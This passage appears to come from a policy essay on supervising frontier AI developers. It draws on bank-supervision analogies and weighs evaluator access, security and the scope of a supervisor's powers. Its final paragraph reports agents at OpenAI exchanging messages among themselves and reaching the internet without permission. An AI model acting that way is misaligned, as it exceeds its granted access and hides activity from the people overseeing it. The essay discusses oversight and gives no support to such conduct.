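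A supervisor with a legal right to all 10 million records would still learn little if she could not recognise a bad one. Legal power would therefore not solve the problem in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published soon after the companies promised to let evaluators in. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop that Brookings held with Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that many existing methods don't suit AI agents that act for long periods with open-ended goals, and that a plan for research on measurement is critical. A report from inside a developer is therefore more convincing if it says which records the assessors could draw from, how they chose them, and how well their methods found problems they had planted.

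### Is it too early to supervise AI developers?

If the worst risks are speculative and nobody can measure them, supervisors might not know what to do with their access. They could demand better paperwork, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors often did, or block useful products because they couldn't tell which were dangerous. Wills accepts that supervisors might be too zealous or arbitrary, and that companies might not know how to comply.

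He answers that supervision is more useful than fixed rules when nobody knows enough to write good ones. Supervisors could build expertise, watch for early signs of danger, and impose strict requirements only once they had evidence that these were necessary. This seems right about the power to inspect but less convincing about the power to give orders, since an official who doesn't understand a model could do real harm by forbidding its release. A government could start with inspection and add stronger powers later, although the SEC's experience at Bear Stearns shows the risk of waiting too long. The disagreement is largely about whether officials would learn faster than the technology changes, which nobody has tested.

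Security is a more practical worry. An agency that held model weights or training secrets would attract hackers, as the OCC's emails about banks did. Soni and Mehraj report that companies also fear evaluators will take their secrets to rivals. But most of the records in the first table are useful without the weights, and supervisors could read the sensitive ones on the company's premises. In the pilot Soni and Mehraj describe, the two outside researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and somebody accompanied them on site. Charnock and colleagues also suggest vetting evaluators and making them wait before they can join a competitor. These precautions reduce the risk of theft, but they could reveal to the company what supervisors suspect.

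Wills also warns that the scope of supervision may grow. An agency that began with catastrophic risks might add privacy, bias and consumer complaints until its staff had little time for the catastrophic ones. Tarullo describes something similar in banking, where leaders' priorities gradually become a long checklist. Wills would limit supervision to the developers of the most capable models and the most serious risks.

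A supervisor with a narrow remit may miss a serious problem that does not look serious at first. In May, OpenAI's staff saw only that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. An official whose remit covered only catastrophes might have ignored this. A law could partly solve this problem by giving supervisors a broad right to inspect developers but a narrow right to give them orders. Supervisors could then ask about strange messages between agents without proving that they were dangerous, but could stop a training run only if they found a risk named in the law. Developers might still object that broad inspections are expensive for them, and that officials who have inspected everything will tend to want more power.
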